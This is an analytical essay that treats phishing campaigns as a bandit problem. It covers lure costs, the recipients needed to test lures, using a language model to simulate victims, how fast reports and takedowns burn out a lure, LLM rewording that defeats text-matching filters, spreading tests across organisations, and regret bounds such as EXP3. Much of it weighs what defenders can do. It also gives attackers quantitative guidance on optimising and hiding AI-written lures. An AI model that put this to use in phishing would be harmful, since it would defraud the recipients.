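The exploration cost is everything a learner gives up to find out which option is best, and here it is mostly not money. Heiding and colleagues put the full cost of an AI email at $0.05, including a cent for replacing web domains that filters have begun to flag. At that price, the larger test based on Braunschweig's figures, with 37,000 recipients per variant, would cost under $4,000.

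Test emails also earn money. Heiding and colleagues assume that a successful phish brings in $136 and that 2.35% of clicks lead to a success, which is the median rate in legitimate online marketing. A click is worth about $3.20 on these assumptions, so a lure with a 10% click rate brings in about $0.32 per email. The share of clicks that lead to a success could well be higher, since the fraud rate in Oest's data was at least 7.42%.

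The attacker's profit depends heavily on the click rate. Heiding and colleagues estimate that at a 54% click rate, an attacker using the AI tool makes $98 an hour more than the global average wage. At 10%, the same calculation gives about $14 more, and an attacker who could earn the average American wage would do better in an ordinary job. Heiding and colleagues also estimate that building the tool costs about $16,000, which the attacker recovers after 9,878 targets. At a 10% click rate, that would take about 69,000 targets. An attacker can now buy a ready-made kit for less than $16,000, but the kit doesn't provide more targets.

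Recipients are the harder constraint, at least for targeted attacks. At TU Braunschweig, an attacker could write to 4,010 people about whom there is public information. Testing two personalised lures on all of them would reliably distinguish a click rate of 10% from one of about 13%, but not from one much closer to 10%. With ten lures sent to 401 people each, the second rate would have to be around 17%. Either test would leave no new recipients for the winning lure. The attacker could email the same people again, but they may have become more suspicious, and defenders may have blocked the lure before the test ended.

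Mass phishers have far more people to write to, but they also need more recipients to compare lures. The Storm botnet's pharmacy emails drew clicks from about 0.003% of addresses. To detect a lure twice as good, its operators would have needed about 780,000 recipients per variant, because the comparison depends on the number of clicks. Even that many recipients would produce only about 24 clicks for one lure and 47 for the other. The test would still have used less than half a percent of the addresses in that campaign, so a mass phisher has enough addresses to detect large differences between a few lures.

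Testing many lures at once is difficult because each one needs its own recipients. Mara, the hypothetical attacker, sent each of her 1,000 variants to 1,000 people, close to the 1,055 that the formula requires to separate a 1% lure from a 0.1% one. A language model could have written another 9,000 variants within hours, but she would have needed nine million more people to test them at the same rate.

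### Can simulated readers replace real ones?

Attackers who use a language model to write lures could perhaps use another to simulate the people who receive them. Simulated readers cost almost nothing, are unlimited in number and don't report emails to the IT department. If their reactions predicted those of real people, attackers could do much of their testing without sending any emails.

In *Can We End the Cat-and-Mouse Game?*, Sato, Ohki and Nishigaki (2025) simulated an attacker refining phishing messages, with a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, playing both the attacker and the victim. In each of 30 rounds, the attacker had 15 strategies and wrote three social media messages with each. The victim rated how likely it was to click the link in each message, from 1 to 10. A genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection, then kept the strategies with the best ratings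 and combined or altered others to make the next 15.

The median strategy's rating rose from about 4.6 in the first round to 7.0 in the last. Early messages relied on discounts and urgency, and later ones on flattery and appeals to the reader's values. When the researchers gave the victim official advice on spotting scams, the ratings still rose, but more slowly. In another version, the victim updated its knowledge after every round. The ratings dropped sharply, recovered, fell a second time around round 17 and then began to rise again.

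The whole search used 1,350 messages and no human recipients. It covered about 360 new strategies. Showing each one to 250 real recipients, as in the comparison between personalised and generic emails, would have required about 90,000 recipients.

But the only evidence that the later messages were better is that the victim model rated them higher. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on real people is uncertain. A rating of 7 out of 10 also doesn't mean that 70% of people would click, though this wouldn't matter to an attacker who only wanted to know which lure was best, as long as the ratings ranked the lures correctly.

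Even the order may be wrong, because a search of this kind favours whatever the simulated reader overrates. If the model responds more to flattery than people do, 30 rounds will produce very flattering messages, whether or not they work on people. The problem may be worse when the same model writes and reads the messages, because it will tend to rate the same things as convincing in both roles.

Even real people are unreliable when they only imagine their reaction. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, showed 180 American workers phishing emails that GPT-4o had written about their own jobs. The participants knew that the emails were simulated, and said they would open the link in 36.9% of them. That is more than three times the rate for personalised AI emails in Braunschweig, and Francia and colleagues warn that their figure can't be used to estimate real clicks.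 However, personalisation raised clicks in Braunschweig and also raised intended clicks in this study, from 31.9% for emails that mentioned only the participant's workplace to 43.0% for those that also mentioned their role, a coworker and a shared project.

In participants' explanations, personal details helped when they matched someone's work and hurt when they didn't. One person distrusted an email that mentioned lesson plans because their job didn't involve any. Others said that a real request would have come by phone or through Microsoft Teams. A simulated reader with the same profile as the writer lacks this information, so it may approve lures that the real recipient would immediately recognize as fake.

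A simulated reader could be useful without being very accurate. Suppose an attacker has 100 lures, only one of them good, and a simulated reader ranks the good one in its top 20 half the time. Testing only those 20 on real people, with 250 recipients each, would take 5,000 recipients instead of the 25,000 needed to test all 100. A random 20 would include the good lure only a fifth of the time, so the simulation would make the test 2.5 times as likely to include it, with the same number of recipients. It is an open question whether any existing model judges phishing emails even this well.

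Researchers could answer it with real clicks. An easy first step would be to have a model rate lures whose field results are known, such as the six from Bethany's university. A useful simulated reader should rate the supervisor's request well above the eclipse offer, and the eclipse offer above the job. But random guessing would order three pretexts correctly one time in six, and the published results may have been in the model's training data. A convincing check would need a few dozen new lures, with the model's ratings recorded before anyone sends them.

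That check would still not show whether the search was just finding messages that the reader overrates. To test this, a university could include messages from the first and last rounds of a simulation like Sato's in a phishing exercise, randomly assigning staff to receive one or the other. If the real click rates were 5% and 10%, about 430 people per group would be enough to show the difference. Bethany's university already runs such exercises every month and has more than 9,000 employees. If the last-round messages did no better than the first, attackers would have little reason to trust the simulation. If they did twice as well, attackers could do their early testing in private, and defenders would see only the lures that passed it.

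## How testing a lure uses it up

When the bakery tests a subject line, subscribers who dislike it ignore it, and the line works just as well on the next 500 people. A phishing test is different because any recipient can report the message, and a defender who acts on the report can block the lure for everyone. Even if a recipient does nothing, a copy stays in their mailbox, where the mail provider can scan it again later.

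Exposure is the number of uses of a lure that a defender could observe. Every email that reaches a mail server adds one, whether or not anybody reads it. Testing on a simulated reader adds none, which is much of its appeal to an attacker. Each copy gives the defender another chance to detect the lure, though a defender can hold a hundred copies and notice nothing. An attacker who tests a lure on real people is therefore probably shortening the time it stays effective.

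### How many uses a lure gets

Suppose a share *r* of recipients report a lure, and defenders act after *k* reports. The attacker sends *s* messages an hour, and blocking the lure takes *L* hours from the *k*th report. On average the attacker sends *k*/*r* messages before the *k*th report and *sL* more while defenders respond:

uses = *k*/*r* + *sL*

Suppose 5% of recipients report the lure, three reports trigger action, and the attacker sends 100 messages an hour. The third report comes after about 60 messages. If blocking then takes eight hours, the attacker sends another 800, for a total of about 860. If it takes one hour, the total is about 160.

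A careful test of the two kinds of AI email from Braunschweig, which had click rates of 3.7% and 10.0%, needs about 250 recipients per variant. If defenders took eight hours to respond, an attacker could finish the test and still have 610 uses of the better lure left. If they took one hour, they would block both lures before the test was over. Defenders would need to respond within 1.9 hours to keep the attacker from finishing the test.

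In this example, responding faster matters much more than getting more people to report. Doubling the number of recipients who report the lure would take away only 30 of the attacker's uses, while each hour cut from the response time would take away 100.

The attacker can also send faster. At 1,000 messages an hour, the attacker can use a lure 1,060 times even if defenders respond in an hour, and can send 250 messages in 15 minutes. But people click only when they read their email. Defenders who can remove messages after delivery, as Microsoft does, will delete some test emails before anyone opens them, and the attacker learns nothing from those. Filters also slow down addresses that send a lot of mail at once, so the attacker would need more addresses.

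A less careful attacker needs fewer uses. Sending each of the two lures to about 30 people and keeping whichever is ahead picks the right one four times out of five. Even the one-hour response allows that, and leaves about 130 uses of the winner. But comparing the two generic emails, at 3.7% and 4.1%, to the same rough standard takes about 3,300 recipients per variant, far more than 860. On these numbers, an attacker can find out that one pretext is much better than another but can't tell whether a small change in wording helps.

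### How quickly people report

Some of the best data on reporting come from *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), which describes an experiment at a company of more than 56,000 people in logistics, finance, transport and IT. Over 15 months, the company sent simulated phishing emails to 14,773 employees and gave about 21,000 employees a button for reporting suspicious messages.

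Employees who frequently used computers reported 22% of the simulated emails they received, compared with 10.2% for those who used them infrequently and 7.6% for those who used them only for repetitive work in one specialised program. Reporting did not decline during the experiment, and people who got positive feedback on a correct report later reported more.

My illustrative 5% might therefore look too low, but real attacks provide a rough check. In the last five months, employees reported 918 genuine phishing emails. The researchers searched incoming mail for similar messages and found 252 campaigns totalling 28,830 emails, so there were about three reports per 100 emails. Most of the company's employees didn't have the button, so the rate among those who did was probably higher.

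A defender might wait for a third report because many reported emails are harmless. In the same data, employees reported 7,191 emails that were not part of the exercise, of which 3,531 were harmless and 2,371 were spam or unwanted newsletters. Blocking on a single report would have stopped a lot of real mail. The company ran each reported email through a second filter, which left its staff about 1.5 emails a day to judge by hand. With a check like that, a defender could act on the first report, which in the illustration would stop the lure 40 uses sooner.

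Reports also take time. About 10% arrived within five minutes of the email, 20% within 15 minutes, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if a phisher targeted 100 people in a company of 1,000, between 8 and 25 would report the email, and that one report would very likely arrive within five minutes. That is true with 25 reports, where the chance is about 93%, but with only eight it is about 57%.

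The formula treats reports as instant, so it underestimates how many emails the attacker can send before the reports arrive. If 22% of recipients report and the attacker sends 100 emails an hour, the third report should come after 14 emails under the formula. With the measured delays, it comes after roughly 36 minutes, when the attacker has sent about 60 emails. Where only 7.6% report, it takes more than an hour.

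That is still much faster than the average of nearly nine hours that Oest and colleagues measured between the first victim's visit to a phishing site and the site's detection. The comparison is rough because they counted a site as detected when its address appeared in a feed of known phishing addresses, not when somebody first reported an email.

### How long phishing sites stay up

I know of no direct measurement of *L* for a lure. The closest thing is how long phishing websites stay up after defenders learn about them. This is an imperfect guide because a filter may recognise the email long before anyone takes the site down, and an attacker can put a new link in an old email.

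In the data from Oest and colleagues, the average attack lasted 21 hours from the first victim's visit to the last. After detection, browser warnings took about seven hours to reach their full effect.

*7 Days Later* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) followed a much wider range of sites. For five months, the study took phishing addresses from the feed of the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, and checked every half hour whether each site was still up. The 286,237 addresses lasted a median of 5.46 hours after detection, but a minority lasted for days or weeks, which raised the mean to 54 hours. The median was 1.76 hours for sites imitating the US Postal Service and 8.68 hours for those imitating Facebook. Google Safe Browsing, the list behind the warnings in Chrome, Firefox and Safari, flagged only 18.4% of the addresses, after an average of 4.5 days.

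*INFERMAL* (2025), a study of domains that criminals registered themselves, found shorter lifetimes. Its researchers reported 768 phishing domains to registrars, the companies that sell domain names. These domains stayed up for an average of 70 minutes, compared with 61 minutes for domains they didn't report. The extra reports made little difference, perhaps because the registrars already subscribed to lists of abusive domains. Three registrars had median times of a few minutes, while one took nearly four and a half hours.

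The table puts these times into the formula in place of *L*, keeping the other illustrative values.

| Time used for *L* | Hours | Uses of the lure |
|---|---|---|
| *INFERMAL*: average for reported domains | 1.2 | 180 |
| Lee and colleagues: median for fake US Postal Service sites | 1.8 | 240 |
| Lee and colleagues: median for all sites | 5.5 | 610 |
| Oest and colleagues: detection to full effect of browser warnings | 7 | 760 |
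| Lee and colleagues: mean for all sites | 54 | 5,460 |

Only the two fastest responses would stop an attacker from reaching 250 uses. If taking down the site were the only defense, an attacker sending 100 emails an hour could therefore usually finish a careful test of a large difference. The third report may also come later than the formula assumes, which would help the attacker further.

Two other figures look worse for defenders than they are. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) gives a median of 16.3 days between the registration of a malicious domain and its detection. But an attacker can register a domain and leave it idle, so those days include time when there was nothing to detect. Lee and colleagues found that sites whose appearance changed more than 100 times had a median life of 17 days, compared with 1.93 hours for sites that barely changed. They take this as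 evidence that visual changes prolong an attack, which may be partly true. But a crawler that visits every half hour can't record 100 changes on a site that lasts less than two days, so long-lived sites were bound to dominate that group.

### Options that expire

*Mortal Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chakrabarti, Kumar and colleagues, 2008) studies a learner choosing among options, called arms, that die and are replaced by new ones. Its motivating example is online advertising, where an ad disappears when the advertiser's budget runs out or the season ends. In one version of the model, an arm dies after a certain number of uses, and in another it dies with a fixed probability in every round. A lure partly fits both versions, because reports depend on how much it is used and the defender's response depends on how much time has passed.

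Suppose for now that one use reveals exactly how good an arm is. The best strategy is to try a new arm, keep it until it dies if its payoff is above some threshold, and otherwise move on to another. Let *A* be the average payoff of a new arm, *P* the chance that a new arm beats the threshold, *M* the average payoff of those that do, and *T* the average lifetime in uses. The learner's average payoff per round is then

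[*A* + *P*(*T* − 1)*M*] / [1 + *P*(*T* − 1)]

Trying a new arm takes one round and earns *A* on average. With probability *P*, the learner keeps the arm for another *T* − 1 rounds and earns *M* in each. The formula divides the expected earnings by the expected number of rounds. Chakrabarti and colleagues prove that no strategy earns more per round in the long run than this formula gives with the best choice of threshold.

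In the ordinary bandit problem, the learner eventually finds the best arm and the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Here it doesn't, because arms expire and the learner has to keep searching for replacements. If payoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a learner can average at most 1/(1 + √(1/*T*)) per round, where *T* is the number of rounds an arm lasts. That is 0.99 when arms last 10,000 rounds, 0.91 when they last 100, and 0.76 when they last ten.

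A phisher does worse than this, because they learn almost nothing about a lure from one email. Suppose one lure in ten has a click rate of 10% and the rest have 3.7%, and the attacker tests each on 250 people with a test that is always right. On average, the attacker will need ten lures and 2,500 recipients to find a good one. If lures last 10,000 uses, the good lure has 9,750 left after the test, and the overall click rate is 8.8%. If they last 860 uses, it has 610 left and the overall rate is 5.4%. If they last 160, they wear out before the test ends, and sending lures at random gets 4.3%.

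Fast blocking reduces the benefit of testing, but the attacker can recover some of the loss with a cruder test. For example, they can send each lure to 30 people and keep it if at least three click. This test often keeps bad lures and throws away good ones, but with lures that last 160 uses, it still raises the click rate from 4.3% to about 5.1%.

Chakrabarti and colleagues also simulated a learner that ignores mortality. With 1,000 arms, a standard algorithm did almost as badly as choosing at random, even at the longest lifetimes they tried. It could use each arm only about 100 times before the arm died, and it spent nearly all of those uses exploring. The same algorithm did far better with a small random subset of 4 to 40 arms at a time. A phisher with 1,000 AI-written variants is in a similar position. Most of the variants are useless for learning, and the attacker would do better to test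 a handful and settle for a fairly good one.

*Reducing Exploration of Dying Arms in Mortal Bandits* (Tracà, Rudin and Yan, 2019) later showed that a learner does better if it stops exploring arms that are about to expire, and confirmed this with click data from Yahoo's news page. Phishers would find this refinement hard to use because they can at best guess when a filter will catch a lure, whereas a website usually knows when it will retire an article.

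These models let arms die by chance or on schedule, whereas a filter blocks a lure because people have used it. *Rotting Bandits* (Levine, Crammer and Mannor, 2017) comes closer to this by analysing arms whose payoff falls with each use. *An Adaptive Approach for Infinitely Many-armed Bandits under Generalized Rotting Constraints* (Kim, Vojnović and Yun, 2024) goes further by letting an adversary decide, after each use, whether to cut the arm's payoff and by how much. The learner can always draw new arms, just as an attacker with a language model can always write new lures. When payoffs are evenly spread at first, the learner's unavoidable loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of cuts. Defenders who halve the life of every lure make twice as many cuts over the same number of emails, which raises that loss by about 40%.

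Short-lived options can still be worth testing. In *Short-lived High-volume Multi-A(rmed)/B(andits) Testing*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2023) worked with Glance, a company that shows content cards on phone lock screens. Its staff produce hundreds of cards an hour, and each card is available for at most 48 hours. The researchers tried an algorithm that tests cards in stages and drops the weak ones along the way. It got 7.48% more click-throughs per user per day than the company's existing recommender, a neural network.

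A short-lived card can still get plenty of uses if its audience is large. Likewise, a short-lived lure can still reach many people if the phisher sends very quickly, because the formula depends on *sL*, not *L* alone. But Glance doesn't withdraw a card sooner because more people have seen it, whereas a phisher who sends ten times as many emails an hour also reaches the third report much sooner.

### Spreading the test across organisations

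So far, every report has gone to the same defender. An attacker could instead send 250 test emails to 25 organisations, ten to each. With a 5% reporting rate, any one organisation has about a 1.2% chance of getting three or more reports, and there is about a 75% chance that none of them reaches that threshold. Together they would receive 12 or 13 reports on average, about four times what a single defender needed.

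This is a serious objection, because some phishing is already spread this thinly. The emails that Abnormal AI traced to one phishing service averaged about 39 per organisation over six months. At a 5% reporting rate, that is about two reports per organisation, below a threshold of three. These emails may have been ordinary mailings rather than tests.

Spreading the test has little downside for the attacker. Organisations differ, but sending five copies of each lure to every organisation keeps the comparison fair. However, the attacker must find 25 organisations whose defenders are separate. If most of them use the same mail provider, and the provider pools their reports, the attacker loses the benefit of spreading the test.

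Lowering the threshold to one report helps a bit, because each organisation then has a 40% chance of noticing. But most of the ten emails will have arrived by the time one does, and the other organisations will learn nothing unless someone tells them.

Pitsillidis, Levchenko and colleagues (2010) observe in *Botnet Judo* that sharing worked when one body could gather the information centrally, as with blocklists of sending addresses. It floundered when organisations had to exchange samples of mail, for reasons that included privacy and logistics. Reports of phishing emails are samples of mail and often contain an employee's name and project, so the same problem is likely to come up.

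### Emails that share no text

Defenders also have to recognise when several reports are about the same lure. If every recipient gets a different email, three reports may look like three separate attacks.

If defenders can link only a share *q* of a lure's emails to each other, the rate of useful reports falls from *r* to *rq*, and the attacker gets *k*/(*rq*) + *sL* uses. With the illustrative values and a one-hour response, the lure gets 700 uses instead of 160 when *q* is 10%. To keep it to 250, defenders would have to link 40% of the emails, and their filter would still deliver the other 60%.

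Botnet Judo was an impressive answer to an earlier version of this problem, in which botnets varied their spam using templates with slots that each infected machine filled in differently. Pitsillidis and colleagues ran captured bots in a contained environment and collected the emails the bots tried to send. Their program looked for stretches of at least six characters that appeared in every message, which they called anchors. It then decided whether each slot between the anchors held random characters or a choice from a fixed list. From this it wrote a pattern that matched anything the template could produce.

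For the Storm botnet's pharmacy spam, and for the messages it used to spread itself, 1,000 examples were enough for the program to write patterns that matched all 4,000 test messages from each template. With 50 examples the patterns missed 0.06% of the messages on average, and with ten they missed 14%. At 1,000 examples, none of the patterns for Storm's spam matched any legitimate mail in the researchers' collections. Short stock tips with no link in them were harder, and with 50 examples the program could write a safe pattern for only 43% of the templates.

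The method was also fast, since each bot in the later tests sent 118 to 194 messages a minute. At that rate, one captive bot would produce 1,000 examples in under ten minutes. One pattern could then stop a lot of spam, because Storm had sent almost 350 million messages in one campaign from nine templates.

I don't think the text matching carries over to emails written by a language model. It depends on anchors shared between messages, and two good rewordings of an email may share nothing but common words. Pitsillidis and colleagues expected that a more complex way of generating spam would defeat their program, but suggested that spammers might not bother because templates were easy to use and heavy scrambling would make a message less persuasive. Language models weaken both reasons because they can rewrite an entire email fluently without changing its request.

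Defenders could group emails by meaning instead, for example by having a model pick out every message that claims an account is suspended. But banks sometimes send real emails saying this. Botnet Judo was safe because its patterns were so narrow that ordinary mail almost never matched them, and a filter based on meaning gives up much of that safety.

Two other parts of the approach carry over. The first is looking for whatever the attacker hasn't varied, which used to include the text and is now more often the link, the server or the account that receives the money. Cofense found that 94% of single-use web addresses ran on infrastructure it had seen before, which suggests that *q* could be fairly high for attackers who reuse their servers.

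Defenders could also study lures at their source. A researcher who got hold of a phishing kit, or a subscription to a phishing service, could generate lures with it and study what they have in common before victims report any. This would be harder than running a captive bot, because a kit's operator has to supply the pretext and the targets. It also wouldn't help against attackers who build their own tools.

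### Pretexts that outlast their wording

I think the strongest objection is that blocking a lure doesn't erase what the attacker learned from it. Suppose a filter blocks an email that poses as a request from the recipient's supervisor. The attacker still knows that fake supervisor requests work better than fake job offers, and can have a language model write a new one in seconds.

This sort of knowledge also takes few messages to gain. An attacker could confirm the gap Bethany and colleagues found between those two pretexts with 56 recipients per variant. Even a one-hour response, which allows 160 uses, comes too late to prevent that. The attacker can also pool results across many wordings of each pretext, so no single wording gets much exposure.

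Research on bandits suggests that lessons like this are valuable. *Lifelong Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet, 2020) studies a learner that faces one set of arms after another. Because the old arms are gone, the learner carries over only a sense of how much exploring is worthwhile. In simulations, this alone beat earlier methods on mortal bandits, where arms expire. A phisher who remembers which pretexts worked carries over more than that.

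Pretexts lose their effect, some faster than others. The offer of solar eclipse glasses was useless the day after the eclipse. A request from a supervisor could work for years, though less well on people who have already seen one. The attacker also has to learn again what works for a different audience, since a pretext that suits a university may not suit a hospital.

The bigger limit is that attackers can find only so many large differences in click rate between lures. Once an attacker has settled on the supervisor's request, the remaining improvements are probably smaller. Raising its click rate from 21.67% to 24% would be a decent gain, but confirming it would take about 5,100 recipients per variant, or about 460 if the attacker were willing to be right only four times out of five. The attacker could manage this rougher test if defenders took eight hours to respond, but if they took one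 hour, the attacker would have to pool results across wordings that defenders couldn't link.

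## What regret bounds promise an attacker

An attacker can let a bandit algorithm shift a mailing towards better lures as results come in, instead of finishing a test before the main mailing. Theorists have proved limits on how many clicks such an algorithm can lose while it learns. Some of these limits hold however the click rates change, which seems bad for defenders.

This loss is the regret that the bakery's test illustrated. To define it exactly, suppose an attacker has *K* lures and sends *T* messages, each to a different person. Let *xᵢ*(*t*) be 1 if person *t* would click on lure *i* and 0 if not. As in any bandit problem, the attacker sees only the result of the lure each person was sent. If *G* is the number of clicks the attacker gets, then

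regret = max*ᵢ* [*xᵢ*(1) + *xᵢ*(2) + … + *xᵢ*(*T*)] − *G*

Regret is the number of clicks the best single lure would have earned if the attacker had sent it to everyone, minus the number the attacker actually got. If the best lure would have earned 1,000 clicks and the attacker got 900, the regret is 100. When regret grows more slowly than the number of messages, *T*, the loss per message shrinks towards zero, and the attacker eventually does about as well per message as if they had known the best lure from the start. If regret grows in proportion to *T*, the loss per message does not shrink.

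### If click rates stay fixed

The easiest case for an attacker is when every lure has a fixed click rate. For example, the two kinds of AI email from Braunschweig had rates of 3.7% and 10.0%. If those rates stayed fixed, an attacker would lose 0.063 clicks on average each time they sent the worse one, so their regret would depend only on how often they did that.

*Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) describes a popular method called the upper confidence bound. After each result, the algorithm calculates the highest plausible click rate for each lure, then sends the lure with the highest such rate. A lure with few results gets another chance because its range of plausible rates is wide, but one that has failed hundreds of times does not.

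With a method like this, regret grows only with the logarithm of *T*, and no algorithm that copes with all possible click rates can do better in the long run. If the worse lure has click rate *p* and the better one *q*, the algorithm must send the worse one to at least about ln *T* / kl(*p*, *q*) people, where

kl(*p*, *q*) = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how quickly results from a lure with rate *p* rule out a rate of *q*. For 3.7% and 10.0% it is 0.0284. Over 10,000 messages, the attacker must therefore send the worse lure to about 325 people, losing about 20 of the 1,000 clicks the better lure would have received. Over a million messages, the loss is about 31 clicks out of 100,000.

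Not every method comes close to this limit at low click rates. One standard guarantee for the upper confidence bound, with a typical setting, allows a loss of 880 clicks over 10,000 messages. This guarantee is useless because sending only the worse lure would lose 630 clicks. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi also describe KL-UCB, a refinement that uses the formula above and nearly reaches the limit.

### If click rates can change in any way

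Real click rates don't stay fixed, because filters change and people hear warnings. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) drops the assumption of fixed rates. In its model, an opponent decides in advance whether each person will click on each lure, and those decisions can follow any pattern.

An attacker in this model is guaranteed nothing unless they choose lures partly at random. If their method is predictable, an opponent who knows it can work out which lure comes next and make that one fail while another would have succeeded. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi show that over 1,000 messages such an attacker can get no clicks at all, although some single lure would have earned at least 500.

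The algorithm that Auer and colleagues proposed is called EXP3, short for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation". It works as follows:

1. Give every lure a weight of 1.
2. Set each lure's probability to (1 − *γ*) times its share of the total weight, plus *γ*/*K*. The number *γ* is the share of messages that the algorithm spends on trying lures uniformly at random.
3. Draw a lure with these probabilities, send it, and see whether the person clicks. Divide the result (1 or 0) by the probability of the lure that was sent. This is its estimated reward, and every other lure's estimated reward is 0.
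4. Multiply the weight of the lure by e raised to the power *γ* × (estimated reward) / *K*, then go back to step 2.

Suppose there are 50 lures and *γ* is 0.107. Each lure starts with a 2% probability of being sent. If the first message uses lure 7 and the person clicks, the estimated reward is 1/0.02 = 50, which raises lure 7's weight from 1 to 1.11 and its probability from 2% to about 2.2%. If the person doesn't click, the weights and probabilities stay the same.

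The division in step 3 corrects for the results the attacker never sees. A lure sent to 2% of people gets only about 2% of the clicks it would get if everyone received it, so the algorithm counts each click 50 times, which makes the total correct on average. If a lure has done badly and its probability has fallen to about 0.2%, a single click nearly triples its weight, so a lure that starts working again can recover quickly.

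Auer and colleagues prove that the average regret of EXP3 is at most

2.63 × √(*gK* ln *K*)

where *g* is the most clicks that any one lure could earn. The attacker needs an estimate of *g* beforehand to choose *γ*. (The value of 0.107 suits 50 lures and 10,000 clicks.) The exact constant is 2√(e − 1), or about 2.62.

With 50 lures, the bound is larger than *g* until *g* reaches about 1,340. Below that, EXP3 could get no clicks and still meet its guarantee. At a click rate of 10%, getting 1,340 clicks takes about 13,400 messages. The table shows how this threshold depends on the number of lures.

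| Lures | Clicks the best lure must be able to earn | Messages, if its click rate is 10% | Messages, if its click rate is 0.003% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 100 | 320,000 |
| 10 | 160 | 1,600 | 5.3 million |
| 50 | 1,340 | 13,400 | 45 million |
| 1,000 | 47,500 | 475,000 | 1.6 billion |

The last column uses the click rate of the Storm botnet's pharmacy campaign. That campaign was large enough for the guarantee to be informative with 50 lures, but not with 1,000.

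Passing the threshold doesn't mean much either. If one of the 50 lures gets 10% and the rest get 3.7%, choosing lures at random gets 38% as many clicks as sending only the best one. EXP3's guarantee doesn't beat random sending until about 35,000 messages. After 100,000 messages, EXP3 is guaranteed about 6,300 clicks, compared with 3,800 for random sending and 10,000 for the best lure.

The bound only limits EXP3's regret in the worst case, so an attacker may learn much faster than it suggests. When click rates are fixed, an algorithm designed for that case could get about 8,700 clicks from the same 100,000 messages.

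The worst case is a set of lures whose click rates are just too close to tell apart. Auer and colleagues prove that for any number of messages, some set of click rates gives every algorithm a regret of at least √(*KT*)/20 clicks. With *K* = 50 lures and *T* = 100,000 messages, their construction has 49 lures at 50% and one at about 50.6%. This is consistent with the logarithmic result, which assumes that click rates stay fixed as *T* grows, while here the gap between them shrinks. Phishing lures that differ only by small changes of wording resemble this case.

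EXP3's guarantee also covers only the average over many runs. Results vary so much that regret in a single run can be of order *T*^(3/4) instead of √*T*. For 100,000 messages, that is about 5,600 rather than 320, ignoring constants. Auer and colleagues give a modified version that keeps regret low with high probability, which would suit a phisher who runs only one campaign.

### Defenders who react

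The main problem with applying regret bounds to phishing is that defenders react to what the attacker sends. The algorithm's bound can still hold, but low regret no longer means that the attacker did well.

Suppose a defender blocks any lure after 100 uses. The attacker has two lures, A with a click rate of 10% and B with 4%, and alternates between them for 200 messages. With 100 uses of each, the attacker can expect 14 clicks. Because A stayed unblocked almost to the end, under the regret formula sending only A would have produced clicks from 10% of all 200 people, or about 20. The regret is therefore about 6, which suggests that the attacker should have sent only A. But the defender would then have blocked A halfway through, and the attacker would have had only 10 clicks.

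Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) point out in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that ordinary regret compares the learner with an impossible competitor, who makes different choices while the opponent still reacts to the learner's. They propose policy regret, which compares the learner with the best single option if the opponent had reacted to that option throughout. In the example, the best single lure would have earned 10 clicks and the attacker earned 14, so the policy regret is −4.

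Ordinary regret can also understate an attacker's mistakes. If a phisher is so clumsy that the defender starts blocking everything they send, every lure earns nothing, so the phisher accumulates no further regret.

### What the defender remembers

How low an attacker can keep policy regret depends on how long the defender keeps reacting to each of the attacker's past moves. Arora and colleagues prove that if this time is unlimited, no algorithm can guarantee that policy regret grows more slowly than *T*. Their proof uses an opponent who looks only at the learner's first move and, if it was one particular choice, punishes the learner forever.

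In a phishing version, a mail provider might permanently block any sender whose first message poses as a bank, but let through one whose first message poses as a parcel company. An attacker who picks between the two at random, and would otherwise get a 10% click rate, loses on average half of the 1,000 clicks available from 10,000 messages. Learning doesn't help, because the block is already permanent when the attacker discovers it. Ordinary regret is zero here, since after the first message every lure gets the same click rate, either 10% or zero.

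The attacker can get around this by returning under a different identity, with a new domain or a stolen account. The theorem therefore applies only to the extent that defenders can connect the attacker's new messages to the old ones, which gives them another reason to look at servers and links.

The defender who blocks each lure after 100 uses also keeps a permanent record, but an attacker can easily get low policy regret against this defender. Low policy regret is worth little here, because any single lure soon stops working. Suppose the attacker has 50 lures, one with a 10% click rate and the rest with 3.7%, and 5,000 recipients. The best single lure earns 10 clicks. Sending every lure 100 times earns about 191 clicks, whether or not the attacker learns which lure is best, because all of them get used up.

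Learning helps an attacker only if it has more lures than it needs. With 500 recipients, the attacker needs just five of the 50 lures. Five chosen at random get about 19 clicks on average, while the best five get about 25. A perfect learner therefore gains only about six clicks, because the good lure can go to only 100 people.

Against this defender, the fair comparison is with an attacker who changes lures at the right moments. Auer and colleagues' algorithm EXP3.S has a bound on its regret against any schedule with a limited number of changes. With 50 lures and a schedule that changes lure nine times, the bound guarantees nothing until the attacker has sent about 6.8 million messages, at a 10% click rate. This measure of regret also takes the defender's decisions as given, so it has the same flaw as ordinary regret.

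Attackers can be surer of their results if the defender's reactions depend only on recent messages. Microsoft's limits on fast senders may work like this, since an address that stops sending for a while could recover. If the defender always reacts the same way to the same last *m* messages, an attacker can learn how the defender reacts to a lure by sending it *m* times in a row. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) calls this reaction the "stationary response".

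Arora and colleagues use this fact to adapt any bandit algorithm. The algorithm picks a lure, sends it *τ* times in a row, where *τ* is greater than *m*, and treats the average result of the whole block as one observation. Applying their argument to EXP3's bound gives a policy regret of at most about

2.62 × √(*gτK* ln *K*) + *gm*/*τ*

The first term grows with block length because longer blocks mean fewer decisions to learn from. The second covers the first *m* messages of each block, when the defender is still partly reacting to the previous lure. If block length increases with *T* at the right rate, the total grows as *T*^(2/3).

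With 50 lures, a 10% click rate and a defender who looks back over 100 messages, this guarantee is empty until about 9 million messages, even with the best choice of *τ*. That is 675 times as many as when the defender doesn't react. The number is proportional to *m*, so each additional message the defender looks back over adds about 90,000. An actual attacker might learn much sooner, but the bound doesn't guarantee it.

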